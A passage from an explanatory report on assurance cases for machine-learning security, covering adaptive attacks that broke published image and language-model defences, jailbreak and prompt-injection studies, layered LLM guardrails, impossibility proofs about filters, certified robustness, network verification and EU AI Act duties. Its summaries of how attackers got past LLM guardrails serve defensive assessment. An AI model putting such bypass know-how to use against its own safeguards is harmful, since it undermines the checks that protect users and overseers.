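The testers' independence affects *q*. People who have spent a year building a defence have little incentive to spend another year breaking it, and they are likely to try the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. Outsiders are more likely to try other attacks. They need full access to the model and the code, so that the result holds even if the design leaks.

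The team should set the acceptance criterion before the test starts. Otherwise, it can see a result of 6 signs in 100 and then choose a criterion that allows it.

### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong in the papers that introduced them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven of them relied on making harmful inputs hard for the usual attacks to find, but those inputs still existed. The paper's attacks broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partly, under the threat model stated in each defence's paper.

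After that, more researchers included adaptive attacks in their papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted such attacks, and got past all thirteen. The developers knew what a good test should look like, but their own tests were incomplete. An assessor therefore can't accept "we used an adaptive attack" as evidence, and has to ask what the testers did and how hard they tried.

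AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, leaves less to the tester's judgement because it is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It counts an input as safe only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, measured lower robustness than originally reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

AutoAttack is useful as a minimum test. A team whose image classifier fails it can drop the robustness claim without paying for an outside test. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the designers of a defence may have tuned it, knowingly or not, until AutoAttack's four attacks failed. AutoAttack makes small changes to the pixels of an image, so its results are poor evidence about stickers on a real sign and no evidence about prompts to a language model.

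Defences for language models have done no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's limits, and against prompt injection. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used more computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In a prize competition held as part of the study, human attackers got past every defence they faced.

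These researchers chose which defences to attack and may have chosen ones that looked breakable, so their results don't give the failure rate of all defences. But the defences came from good conferences and well-known groups, and an assessor who receives a new one has little reason to expect better. This affects *p* in the formula above. If the assessor starts out 90% sure that a new defence has a weakness, and a team that would find such a weakness nine times in ten finds nothing, the probability only falls to 47%. Several strong, independent attempts to break the defence would have to fail before the assessor could rely on it.

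No amount of attack testing can show that a component resists every attack, because a cleverer attacker could always come along. This is less of a problem when the claim names a specific attacker, such as one with a week and £500. If testers with the same knowledge as that attacker, but four weeks and £2,000, find nothing, they can reasonably stop, and the developer can explain in the assurance case why they stopped there.

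### Two cases for language models

Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, show what a case for a language model's defences might look like. They work at fortiss, a research institute in Munich, and at IBM. Their subject is an application built on a pretrained model that its developer cannot see inside. They sort its guardrails, the measures that restrict what the model receives, produces or sets in motion, into five layers:

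1. The interface, with access controls, limits on the length of a prompt, and warnings to users.
2. Checks on the prompt before it reaches the model.
3. The model itself, which its developer may have trained to refuse harmful requests.
4. Checks on the output before it reaches the user.
5. Protection after delivery, such as a sealed-off environment in which to run generated code.

A layer for reasoning and reporting sits above these. In it, developers study incidents, judge how well each guardrail is working and update the rules. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues place the assurance case in this layer. They expect some attacks to succeed, and judge a case by how well the system deals with them.

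Two example assurance cases use Goal Structuring Notation. One covers computer-language tasks, such as translating a program from Python to C. Its evidence includes tests that the translated program still does the same thing as the original, and automated searches of the translated program for common weaknesses such as SQL injection. The case also includes the counter-claim that attackers might switch context or introduce complicated edge cases that the guardrails don't cover.

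The case for natural languages splits attacks into those written by hand and those generated by programs. It proposes two filters against generated attacks, one that blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability and one that rewords suspicious prompts. One counter-claim is that instructions hidden in sets of characters can make the model behave unexpectedly. Another is that approximate model inversion attacks will probably remain possible.

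Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations. They report no measured results for either, such as success rates or numbers of attempts, and set no pass marks, so neither case could yet persuade an assessor that a system is secure. The code case also uses the wrong type of evidence for part of its claim. Testing that a translated program still works measures performance, but would give little evidence about how the system handles a program chosen by an attacker.

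Both top claims are about robustness to adversarial attacks in general. To make them testable, a team would have to name an attacker, as in the sign reader's table. This is harder under Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues' definition of an attack, which includes any input that may lead to unintended output, even an innocent mistake. The same claim then covers both a curious user and a professional criminal, although a team could test for the first with ordinary usage data and would need skilled attackers to test for the second.

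The counter-claims, or defeaters, are the most useful part. A team can add each newly discovered attack as a defeater, record which guardrail it beats, and either repair the guardrail or narrow the claim. *The Attacker Moves Second* would supply defeaters immediately, since the twelve defences it tested included filters. Testers should also attack all the layers together, because if the same prompt can get past the input check, the model and the output check, three layers may be hardly better than one.

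### Vassilev's theorem

If researchers keep breaking guardrails, perhaps no guardrails can work. Vassilev, who also led NIST's taxonomy of attacks, published what he presents as a proof of this in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. NIST announced it in June and quoted him as saying that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated the claim without questioning it.

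If the theorem proved this, it would matter a great deal for assurance cases, because an assessor could reject any claim of complete protection without running a test. The proof in Vassilev's preprint has four steps:

1. A policy forbids certain prompts. There are infinitely many of them, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text to it.
2. Choose a number *n*, and for each forbidden prompt *x* consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n*". Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
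3. Now write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of this statement for some *x*, and then outputs that *x*. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*. If *n* is large enough, the program is shorter than *n*.
4. If the program ever found such a proof, it would itself be a short program that outputs *x*, so the statement it had just proved would be false. A reliable checker therefore never accepts a proof of the statement for any *x*, even though it is true of infinitely many.

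Vassilev applies Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem to forbidden prompts and concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system release harmful information.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter doesn't need this length to determine whether the prompt is forbidden. Vassilev introduces his checker with the example of verifying that a certain prompt is forbidden, but his proof uses the statement about program length instead.

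A policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" shows the gap. Infinitely many prompts contain the word, so all four steps apply, and for most of those prompts nobody can prove how long the shortest program must be. But a filter that searches for the word will block them all. A filter that blocks every prompt also lets no attack through. Both filters would be bad products, but Vassilev's conclusion is about every policy and every set of guardrails, so one counterexample is enough to refute it.

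The third step also has a problem. As Vassilev writes it, the program examines every forbidden prompt up to a certain length before moving on to longer ones. To do this, it needs a routine that correctly classifies every prompt as forbidden or allowed, and that routine would be a perfect filter. Searching all prompts instead would avoid this problem, but then the argument would no longer be about forbidden prompts.

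Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a table with the right verdict for each one would be a perfect filter. Vassilev rightly says that there are too many prompts for any organisation to test them all. The table is therefore impossible to build in practice, but this doesn't show that every filter must fail. His proof for the finite case also includes a case where the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. He treats the theorem as satisfied there because the checker rejects the false statement, although the theorem is supposed to produce a true one.

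The preprint's abstract describes the result as an extension of Gödel's theorem to AI. Vassilev's published abstract drops that phrase but still claims "information-theoretic limitations" on security. NIST's announcement keeps the comparison with Gödel. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the proof.

### What can be proved about filters

Other papers from 2026 prove narrower results that do bear on guardrails. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers guards that inspect a language model's output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists only when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm correctly determines whether any given output is forbidden.

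An algorithm that decides whether a text is forbidden can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other direction, we assume that an exact guard exists. We can then decide whether a text is forbidden by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it and running the guard on that prompt. The search always ends because the model can produce every text.

An algorithm can always check whether an output contains a phrase from a banned list, but none can always determine whether a program would ever perform a harmful action. That would require solving Alan Turing's halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. If a policy forbids exactly the programs that would ever perform a harmful action, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a similar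 result for a guardrail between an agent and the computer it uses, and proves that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) examines defences that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. It proves that such a defence cannot simultaneously give similar prompts similar rewrites, leave safe prompts unchanged, and make every output safe. Along a gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, the defence must leave every safe prompt unchanged, right up to the boundary. Because similar prompts must get similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt on the boundary unchanged, and that prompt is not strictly safe.

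The weak point is the idea of a gradual path, since text changes one character at a time. Bhatt and colleagues separately prove that, for finite sets of prompts, a defence that makes every prompt safe must turn some different prompts into the same one. This may matter little if the merged prompts are all harmful. They also acknowledge that the main theorem does not cover blocklists, output filters, human review, or a defence that turns every prompt into the same safe one.

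All of these results still allow a one-sided guarantee. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can keep a checkable list that admits no forbidden program, provided it also refuses some safe ones. For example, the verifier that decides which small extension programs may run inside an operating system's kernel admits only those it can prove safe. A team could include a similar guarantee in its assurance case, as long as the case also reports how many legitimate requests the component refuses.

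An assessor cannot tell from this how often attacks on a particular product succeed. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem does not set a minimum average error rate, and that a guard for an undecidable policy may still be accurate enough to be useful. Where exact enforcement is impossible, they recommend that a policy specify which errors are acceptable, at what rate, in what use and against which adversary. Security researchers had already reached much the same position by breaking defences.

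Vassilev's practical advice is sound even without his theorem. He recommends that red teams (people employed to attack the system) work continuously, that developers update the guardrails against each new attack, and that the organisation prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. Nancy Wang, the chief technology officer of 1Password, told Help Net Security that every change to a model or its prompts should automatically trigger a set of attack tests. These tests would catch old weaknesses that reappear, but a fixed set has the same limitation as AutoAttack, so a team would still need people to invent new attacks.

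Amer and colleagues also show why attackers can matter even when they are a small share of users. Let *α* be the share of uses in which the user is an attacker, *σ* the probability that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and *λ* the smallest loss that would result. The expected loss per use is then at least *ασλ*, however low the guard's average error rate is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 1,000 is an attacker, half the attackers succeed, and each success costs at least £10,000. The expected loss is at least £5 per use, even if the guard makes almost no mistakes with everyone else. An attack test can estimate only *σ*, and the estimate will usually be too low because testers can't count attacks they failed to find.

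## Measuring reliability and proving robustness

Reliability engineers and formal verification specialists want every important claim in an assurance case to rest on a number or a proof. If a developer says that a sign reader misreads fewer than one sign in 10,000, with 95% confidence, an assessor can compare that figure with the target from the hazard analysis, repeat the test, and point to any assumption that looks wrong. The assessor could do none of this if the developer said only that the sign reader was "highly reliable". A proof is better than a test result because it also covers inputs that nobody tested.

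Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* that a team can estimate how often software will receive inputs that expose a fault. This is their reply to an old objection that software has no failure rate, because a program in the same state gives the same output for the same input and so doesn't fail at random as a worn brake does. They think such an estimate is especially reasonable for trained models, which probably still contain faults when they go into use.

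### How many trials a claim needs

The simplest test is to run the component on *n* inputs drawn at random from real use. Suppose it never fails. If its true failure probability is *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the component fails once, the team needs about 47,000 trials in total. If the assessor wants 99.99% confidence instead of 95%, the team needs about 92,000 trials with no failures.

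The trials must be independent. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 30,000 frames in 50 minutes, but they may show only a few hundred signs, and errors tend to persist from frame to frame. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts only the frame in which an object first comes into view. The trials must also all use the same model, so if the team retrains it after 20,000 successes, the count restarts at zero.

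The bound applies only to the failure rate in ordinary use, so it doesn't hold when an attacker chooses the inputs. If one sign in a million has markings that make the sign reader misread it, a test of 30,000 random signs has a 97% chance of including no such sign, but an attacker can copy the markings onto any sign.

If the team tests with attacks instead of ordinary signs and all 30,000 fail, it can bound the success rate only for that attacker using that method. The bound doesn't cover real attackers, because they learn from their failures and change their methods, so their next attempt isn't a random draw from the same set of attacks.

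### Weighting failures by how often inputs occur

Plain testing also ignores what happens close to each tested input. The model reads one photograph of a sign correctly, but it might misread the same photograph with slightly different lighting. Dong and colleagues include this in their estimate of the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into small cells. Each cell must be smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels, so that everything in it should have the same label.
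2. Estimate how often inputs from each cell occur in use. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile.
3. Generate many inputs within each cell and find the share that the model mislabels.
4. Multiply each cell's failure probability by its share of use, and add up the results.

An example with three large regions and invented numbers shows the arithmetic:

| Region | Share of use | Failure probability within the region | Contribution |
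|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Low sun in the camera | 1% | 20% | 0.20% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.38% |

Low sun accounts for only 1% of use but more than half of the failures. The result also depends heavily on the operational profile. If low sun makes up 3% of use and clear daylight 88%, the total failure probability doubles to 0.78% with the same model. An attacker could shine a lamp at the camera and raise the failure probability to at least 20%.

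Dong and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, which they divided into 62,500 cells. The classifier mislabelled 1.8% of the test points, and the method estimated its probability of failure in use at 0.489%, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.490%. That bound looks too low. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, and they report a variance of 0.000004, which makes the standard deviation 0.002 and the bound about 0.88%. The published bound fits only if the figures they call variances are standard deviations. An assessor would have to settle this before relying on the bound.

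For images, the number of cells is too large for anyone to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test a sample of cells. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images:

| Images | Training | Error on test images | Estimated failure probability in use |
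|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) | Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |

The CIFAR-10 results support the method's main idea. The model with the better test score was much more likely to fail when its inputs varied slightly, so a team choosing by test score would have picked the less reliable model.

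The MNIST results are harder to believe. If the test images resemble those in use, a model that misreads one test image in 43 can't misread only one in 2,100 in use. The discrepancy may arise partly because the method counts common images twice, first by sampling from a dataset that already contains more of them and then by giving them more weight.

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to robots. For a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises objects such as pipes and gas tanks, adversarial training improved the estimated reliability but lowered mean average precision from 0.92 to 0.85. For a real wheeled robot that reads five kinds of traffic sign, mean average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and the score for one-way signs fell from 0.99 to 0.52. They warn that such a large loss can make a component less reliable overall.

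The best check on the method comes from CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples. However, CORONET has only 11 inputs, so this agreement gives little assurance that the method's estimates are accurate for images.

Of the method's seven assumptions, the one about missing labels should worry an assessor most. Most cells contain no labelled example, so the method treats the label the model gives most often in such a cell as correct. A model that is wrong throughout the cell will therefore appear perfect there. Dong and colleagues admit that the assumption is strong if the model has regions where it performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label more examples.

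They also argue that a team needn't prove that no failing input exists, because every application has an acceptable level of risk. This is reasonable for accidents but not for attacks, as one of their results shows. They estimated that random changes of up to 0.3 to a particular handwritten digit had about a 6 in 10¹⁹ chance of fooling the model, so random testing would practically never find a failure within that limit. But DeepFool, a standard attack, found a change that fooled the model at a distance of 0.315, only 5% beyond the limit.

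### Dividing up a failure target

Kläs and colleagues start with a reliability target and work out how much of it each source of uncertainty uses up. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. The probability that it misses a sign without giving a warning must be below 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. The team has 100,000 test images of stop signs.

If testing were the only concern, the team could accept fewer than 149 misses. This limit is below 200, or 0.2% of the images, because the true miss rate may be higher than the rate in the sample. Kläs and colleagues then add other considerations one at a time. The table shows how high the upper bound from testing can be at each stage, and how it changes if 0.1% of the test images have wrong labels.

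| What the team takes into account | Limit if all labels are right | Limit if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also, 0.05% of use is outside the operating domain | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also, the component flags at least 30% of its own failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also, the car detects about half of the use outside the domain | 0.25% | 0.15% |

A car leaves the operating domain when it crosses into France, or when Germany changes the design of its signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. They would estimate how often cars leave the domain from fleet records and expert judgement.

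In the next two rows, the team takes credit for checks during operation. In the example, a monitor catches 85 of about 200 failures, or 43%, but with so few failures the team can claim only 30% at the required confidence. For the last row, they suppose that half of the use outside the domain is abroad and that satellite positioning detects 99% of the use abroad. They also recommend more general detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but would not give them credit in the calculation because nobody has a representative sample to test them on.

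Kläs and colleagues assume that each wrong label hides a real failure, so with 0.1% of labels wrong, the team can accept fewer than 64 misses instead of 149. More testing doesn't solve this. At that rate of wrong labels, the team can't use this method to claim fewer than one failure in 10,000, even after a million trials without a recorded failure.

Test data must also be new to the model and representative of its use. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs et al., 2023) presents a tool for recording checks on all three properties in the programming notebooks that data scientists already use. In its example, a program flags traffic-sign images that are probably mislabelled, and a person reviews them. The notebook keeps the code, the result and the version of the data together, so an assessor can run the check again.

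Kläs and colleagues invented their figures to illustrate the method. A real calculation would mix numbers of very different quality, since the count of misses comes from a test and the 0.05% is partly expert opinion. A team could treat attacked signs as outside the operating domain, where the calculation already assumes failure, but it would then have to estimate how often attacks happen. BSI's guidance explains why past failures are a poor basis for that estimate.

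### Randomized smoothing

Certified robustness holds however an attacker works, as long as the attacker's changes stay within a stated range. One way to obtain it is randomized smoothing, whose standard guarantee Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. The component makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise on every pixel value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

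Suppose the top class has a probability of at least *p* under this noise, so that any other class has at most 1 − *p*. Then no change smaller than the following radius can alter the answer:

*r* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a fraction *p* of the standard normal distribution lies. For *p* = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case. Changing the image by a distance *d* moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by *d*. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the top class from those that get a different answer, and the cloud moves straight towards it. The centre of the cloud starts Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations from the boundary and moves *d*/σ standard deviations closer. The probability of the top class therefore falls no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ), which stays above one half as long as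 *d* is less than σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

The component has to estimate *p* by sampling, and the 3/*n* bound applies again. If 300 noisy copies all get the same answer, then with 95% confidence the chance of any other answer is at most about 1%, so *p* is at least about 0.99. This bound holds even if an attacker chooses the image, because the component draws the noise itself. A real system would need more copies, since 95% confidence allows one certificate in 20 to be wrong.

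Randomized smoothing works on a model of any size because it needs only the model's outputs. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the car has to run the model hundreds of times for each image. More noise increases the radius for the same *p*, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers both *p* and accuracy.

The main problem is that a radius of 1.16 is too small to cover a sticker on a real sign. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, a distance of 1.73, which is already outside the guarantee, and a sticker covers many pixels. The certificate is good evidence of robustness to faint changes spread over the whole image, but it is no evidence for the claim about stickered signs.

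A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right. Dong and colleagues point out that a classifier that always answers "dog" is perfectly robust, so the team needs to count the images on which the component is both correct and certified.

### Formal verification of networks

A formal verification tool takes a network, a range of inputs and a requirement on the output. It tries either to prove that the output meets the requirement for every input in the range or to find an input for which it doesn't.

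A small network shows how most of the leading tools work. It has one input, *x*, between −1 and 1, and two units that output whatever they receive if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first unit receives *x*, the second receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs. Suppose the requirement is that the total stays below 1.5. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so a quick calculation gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the requirement. The tool then splits the range at 0. In each half, one unit outputs 0, so the total is at most 1 and the requirement holds.

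Every split creates two smaller problems. In a large network, the tool may have to split on so many units that it can't finish in a reasonable time.

Researchers compare their tools each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. These are the results for the top three tools and for SuperSimple, which its developer kept basic on purpose as a point of comparison:

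| Tool | Problems solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner solved 94% of the problems by proving the requirement in 59% and finding a counterexample in 35%, so the solve rate doesn't measure how many networks were safe. The rate also depends on the mix of problems. Almost a third of them involved sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Some of the image classifiers had between 2.5 and 3.8 million, and three networks that classify traffic signs had between 0.9 and 1.8 million. The largest network had 138 million parameters, still far fewer than the billions in large language models, and it accounted for only 18 problems.

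A network's size, design and training all affect how hard it is to verify. The two vision transformers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their designers had reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible.

One set of problems came from image classifiers that their developers had trained to be easy to certify. Before the competition, the developers ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each classifier, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The requirement was that the answer stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. These are the results for two of the classifiers on CIFAR-10:

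| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proved correct throughout the range | Tool ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The proofs give a lower bound on *R*, the probability of a correct answer throughout the range, and adding the unresolved cases gives an upper bound. *R* is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard classifier and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one. The wide classifier is more accurate on unaltered images, but these results don't show which is more robust. A team that needs a guarantee should choose the standard classifier, because its proven lower bound is higher.

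### Can an assessor rely on the proof?

Verification tools contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 competing tools at least once gave a wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. The organisers award 10 points for a correct result and deduct 150 for a wrong one. They also include problems with hidden counterexamples, to catch tools that claim to have proved a false property.

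An assessor should also check how strong a guarantee a tool gives when it reports that a requirement holds. SobolBox searches for counterexamples and can report success if it finds none, but its developer acknowledges that such results are not sound. Two other tools include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, which would be much better evidence than the tool's own verdict. Until then, a team can at least run two independently written tools and investigate any disagreement.

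Even a correct proof may not fully apply to the deployed model. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and different hardware or software may round differently. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version used to check counterexamples, but concede that borderline cases can still depend on such details. Quantising the model changes its numbers much more, so the quantised version needs its own proof.

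Neural network verification has made progress since 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. In 2026, the main track had 13 tools and 24 sets. Part of the growth in problem sets may reflect the entrants' choices, since they vote on what goes into the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, came second. A new format for writing requirements can also refer to more than one network, so a team could use it to state that a quantised model must agree with the original.

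The more serious objection is that the proved range may be far smaller than the changes an attacker or the weather would cause. One set of problems from 2026 covers slight movements of a robot's camera, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for that range is correct but provides almost no assurance about a robot that drives across a room.

Supporters of formal verification can reply that this is mainly a problem with images. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has only five inputs, such as the position of the other aircraft. Another set of problems requires proofs about controllers over their entire range of states. A proof that covers every input the component can receive holds whether chance or an attacker chooses the input. This is the best case for formal verification, and a team with a small controller should use it.

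To verify a network that processes camera images, some researchers put a second network in front of it. The second network turns a few numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead, into a realistic image, so the tool can check a whole range of distances and surroundings instead of tiny changes to pixels. However, the proof covers only images that the second network can produce, which may not include a real photograph, especially one with an attacker's sticker in it.

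The sentence classifiers have a similar gap. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the tool verifies only the small classifier that takes them as input. The range covers the numbers for a set of reworded versions of the sentence. The designers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger language systems. But an attacker can choose the wording, and the proof doesn't apply to a sentence whose numbers fall outside the range.

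## Meeting requirements set by laws and standards

With hazard analysis, attack tests and proofs, the developer still decides which threats to consider and how much evidence is enough. Regulators and auditors would rather have an outside body make those decisions once for all developers and then check each component against them.

Suppose five suppliers offer cancer-screening models to 40 hospitals, and each supplier has written an assurance case with its own threat model. One reports that testers fooled its model on 2% of scans after a week, and another reports 5% after a month. The hospitals can't tell from these figures which model is more secure. If every hospital reviewed every case, they would carry out 200 reviews, mostly with staff who have never attacked a model. With a common standard, five expert assessments would be enough. The hospitals could also compare the results, because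 all the testers would have had the same knowledge and budget.

Published requirements also help courts by settling in advance much of the question of whether a developer did enough. Without an agreed requirement, a judge has to choose between expert witnesses after an accident. A published requirement can also stop a developer from assuming a conveniently weak attacker. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), by CEN-CENELEC, the two bodies writing the standards for the EU's AI law, adds that such standards give companies legal certainty and help turn regulation into engineering practice.

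All of these benefits depend on requirements specific enough for two assessors to reach the same verdict, but few current requirements are that specific.

### What Article 15 requires

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, biometrics and medical devices. The duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are in Article 15. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page has five paragraphs:

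1. The system must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout its life.
2. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring these properties.
3. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind the figure.
4. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by having a backup. If it keeps learning in use, its developers must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
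5. The system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained models, evasion attacks, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

The article sets no numerical requirement, and one of its two main standards, "as resilient as possible", is stricter than the other, "appropriate". Read literally, the stricter standard could oblige a supplier to run a model hundreds of times per image for randomized smoothing, simply because this is possible. Courts will probably read the paragraphs together and allow for cost, but a supplier can't yet be sure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

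The Act's vocabulary can mislead engineers. Machine-learning researchers usually call resistance to evasion attacks "robustness", but the Act treats these attacks under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" for errors and faults. If a team lists its attack tests only under robustness, the evidence for its cybersecurity claim may cover just passwords and servers.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is also awkward, because a clinic's employee may have permission to query a model and then use those queries to extract patients' records. Paragraph 5 mentions attacks on confidentiality but doesn't obviously cover this employee. The threat model in an assurance case should include authorised users either way.

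### When the duties apply

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force a week earlier and postponed it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late preparation of standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates for Article 15. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices and toys, that certain EU safety laws cover. The Commission had proposed making the start depend on whether standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are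 late.

Article 15 does not directly bind the makers of the stop-sign detector or the sign reader. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that for cars, aircraft and trains the Act relies on each sector's own legislation to bring in requirements for AI. The Omnibus moves machinery into the same group, and the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the AI requirements to the machinery rules.

The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its provider (the company that puts it on the market) intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A model that stops lift doors from closing on someone would qualify, unlike one that only shortens waiting times. This sensibly limits paperwork, but an attacker can misuse a component in ways its provider never intended,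 so a team still needs a hazard analysis to find out what a compromised component could do.

Under a further concession, suppliers that lawfully sold at least one unit of a product before the relevant date can keep selling that product without meeting the new duties until they significantly change its design. This may discourage security fixes. If retraining a model to withstand a new attack counted as a significant change, a supplier could avoid having to bring the whole system into compliance by leaving the weakness alone.

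### The standards that should fill in the detail

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that chooses not to must demonstrate compliance another way.

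The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC published in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records that it was cited in October. The standard helps a company meet Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, so it governs how the company controls and documents its work. A company could follow it carefully and still sell a model that an attacker can mislead with a sticker.

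The standard for cybersecurity under Article 15 is still a draft. In CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, which went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, a provider works through these steps:

1. Describe the system's assets, its context and the conditions in which it operates.
2. Identify its vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them.
3. Decide which of the resulting risks matter and which are acceptable.
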